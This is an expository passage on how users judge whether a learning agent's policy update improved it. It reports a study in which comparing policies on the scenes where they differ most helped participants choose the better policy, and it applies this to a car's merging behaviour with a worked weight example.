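The board on which participants compared the two policies greatly affected how often they chose the better one. When an update had not improved the agent overall, participants who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who watched the board where the policies' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time. The new policy often did look better on the corrected board, so participants had good reason to be misled. They also felt that the corrected board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

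Everyone had the same scoring rule instead of their own preferences, and the agent was not a robot. Solomon and colleagues also used that rule to find the most revealing boards, but a robot does not have access to its user's true reward. It could still look for scenes where the old and new policies behave most differently.

For a car, this means showing the passenger more than the merge they have just answered questions about. Suppose an update changed the weights from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.2, 0). In the original traffic, the car would choose the brisk merge with either set of weights, so the passenger would see no change. In the lighter traffic from the earlier example, the car would switch from the patient merge to the hurried one, and the passenger could see that it no longer gave the gap any weight.
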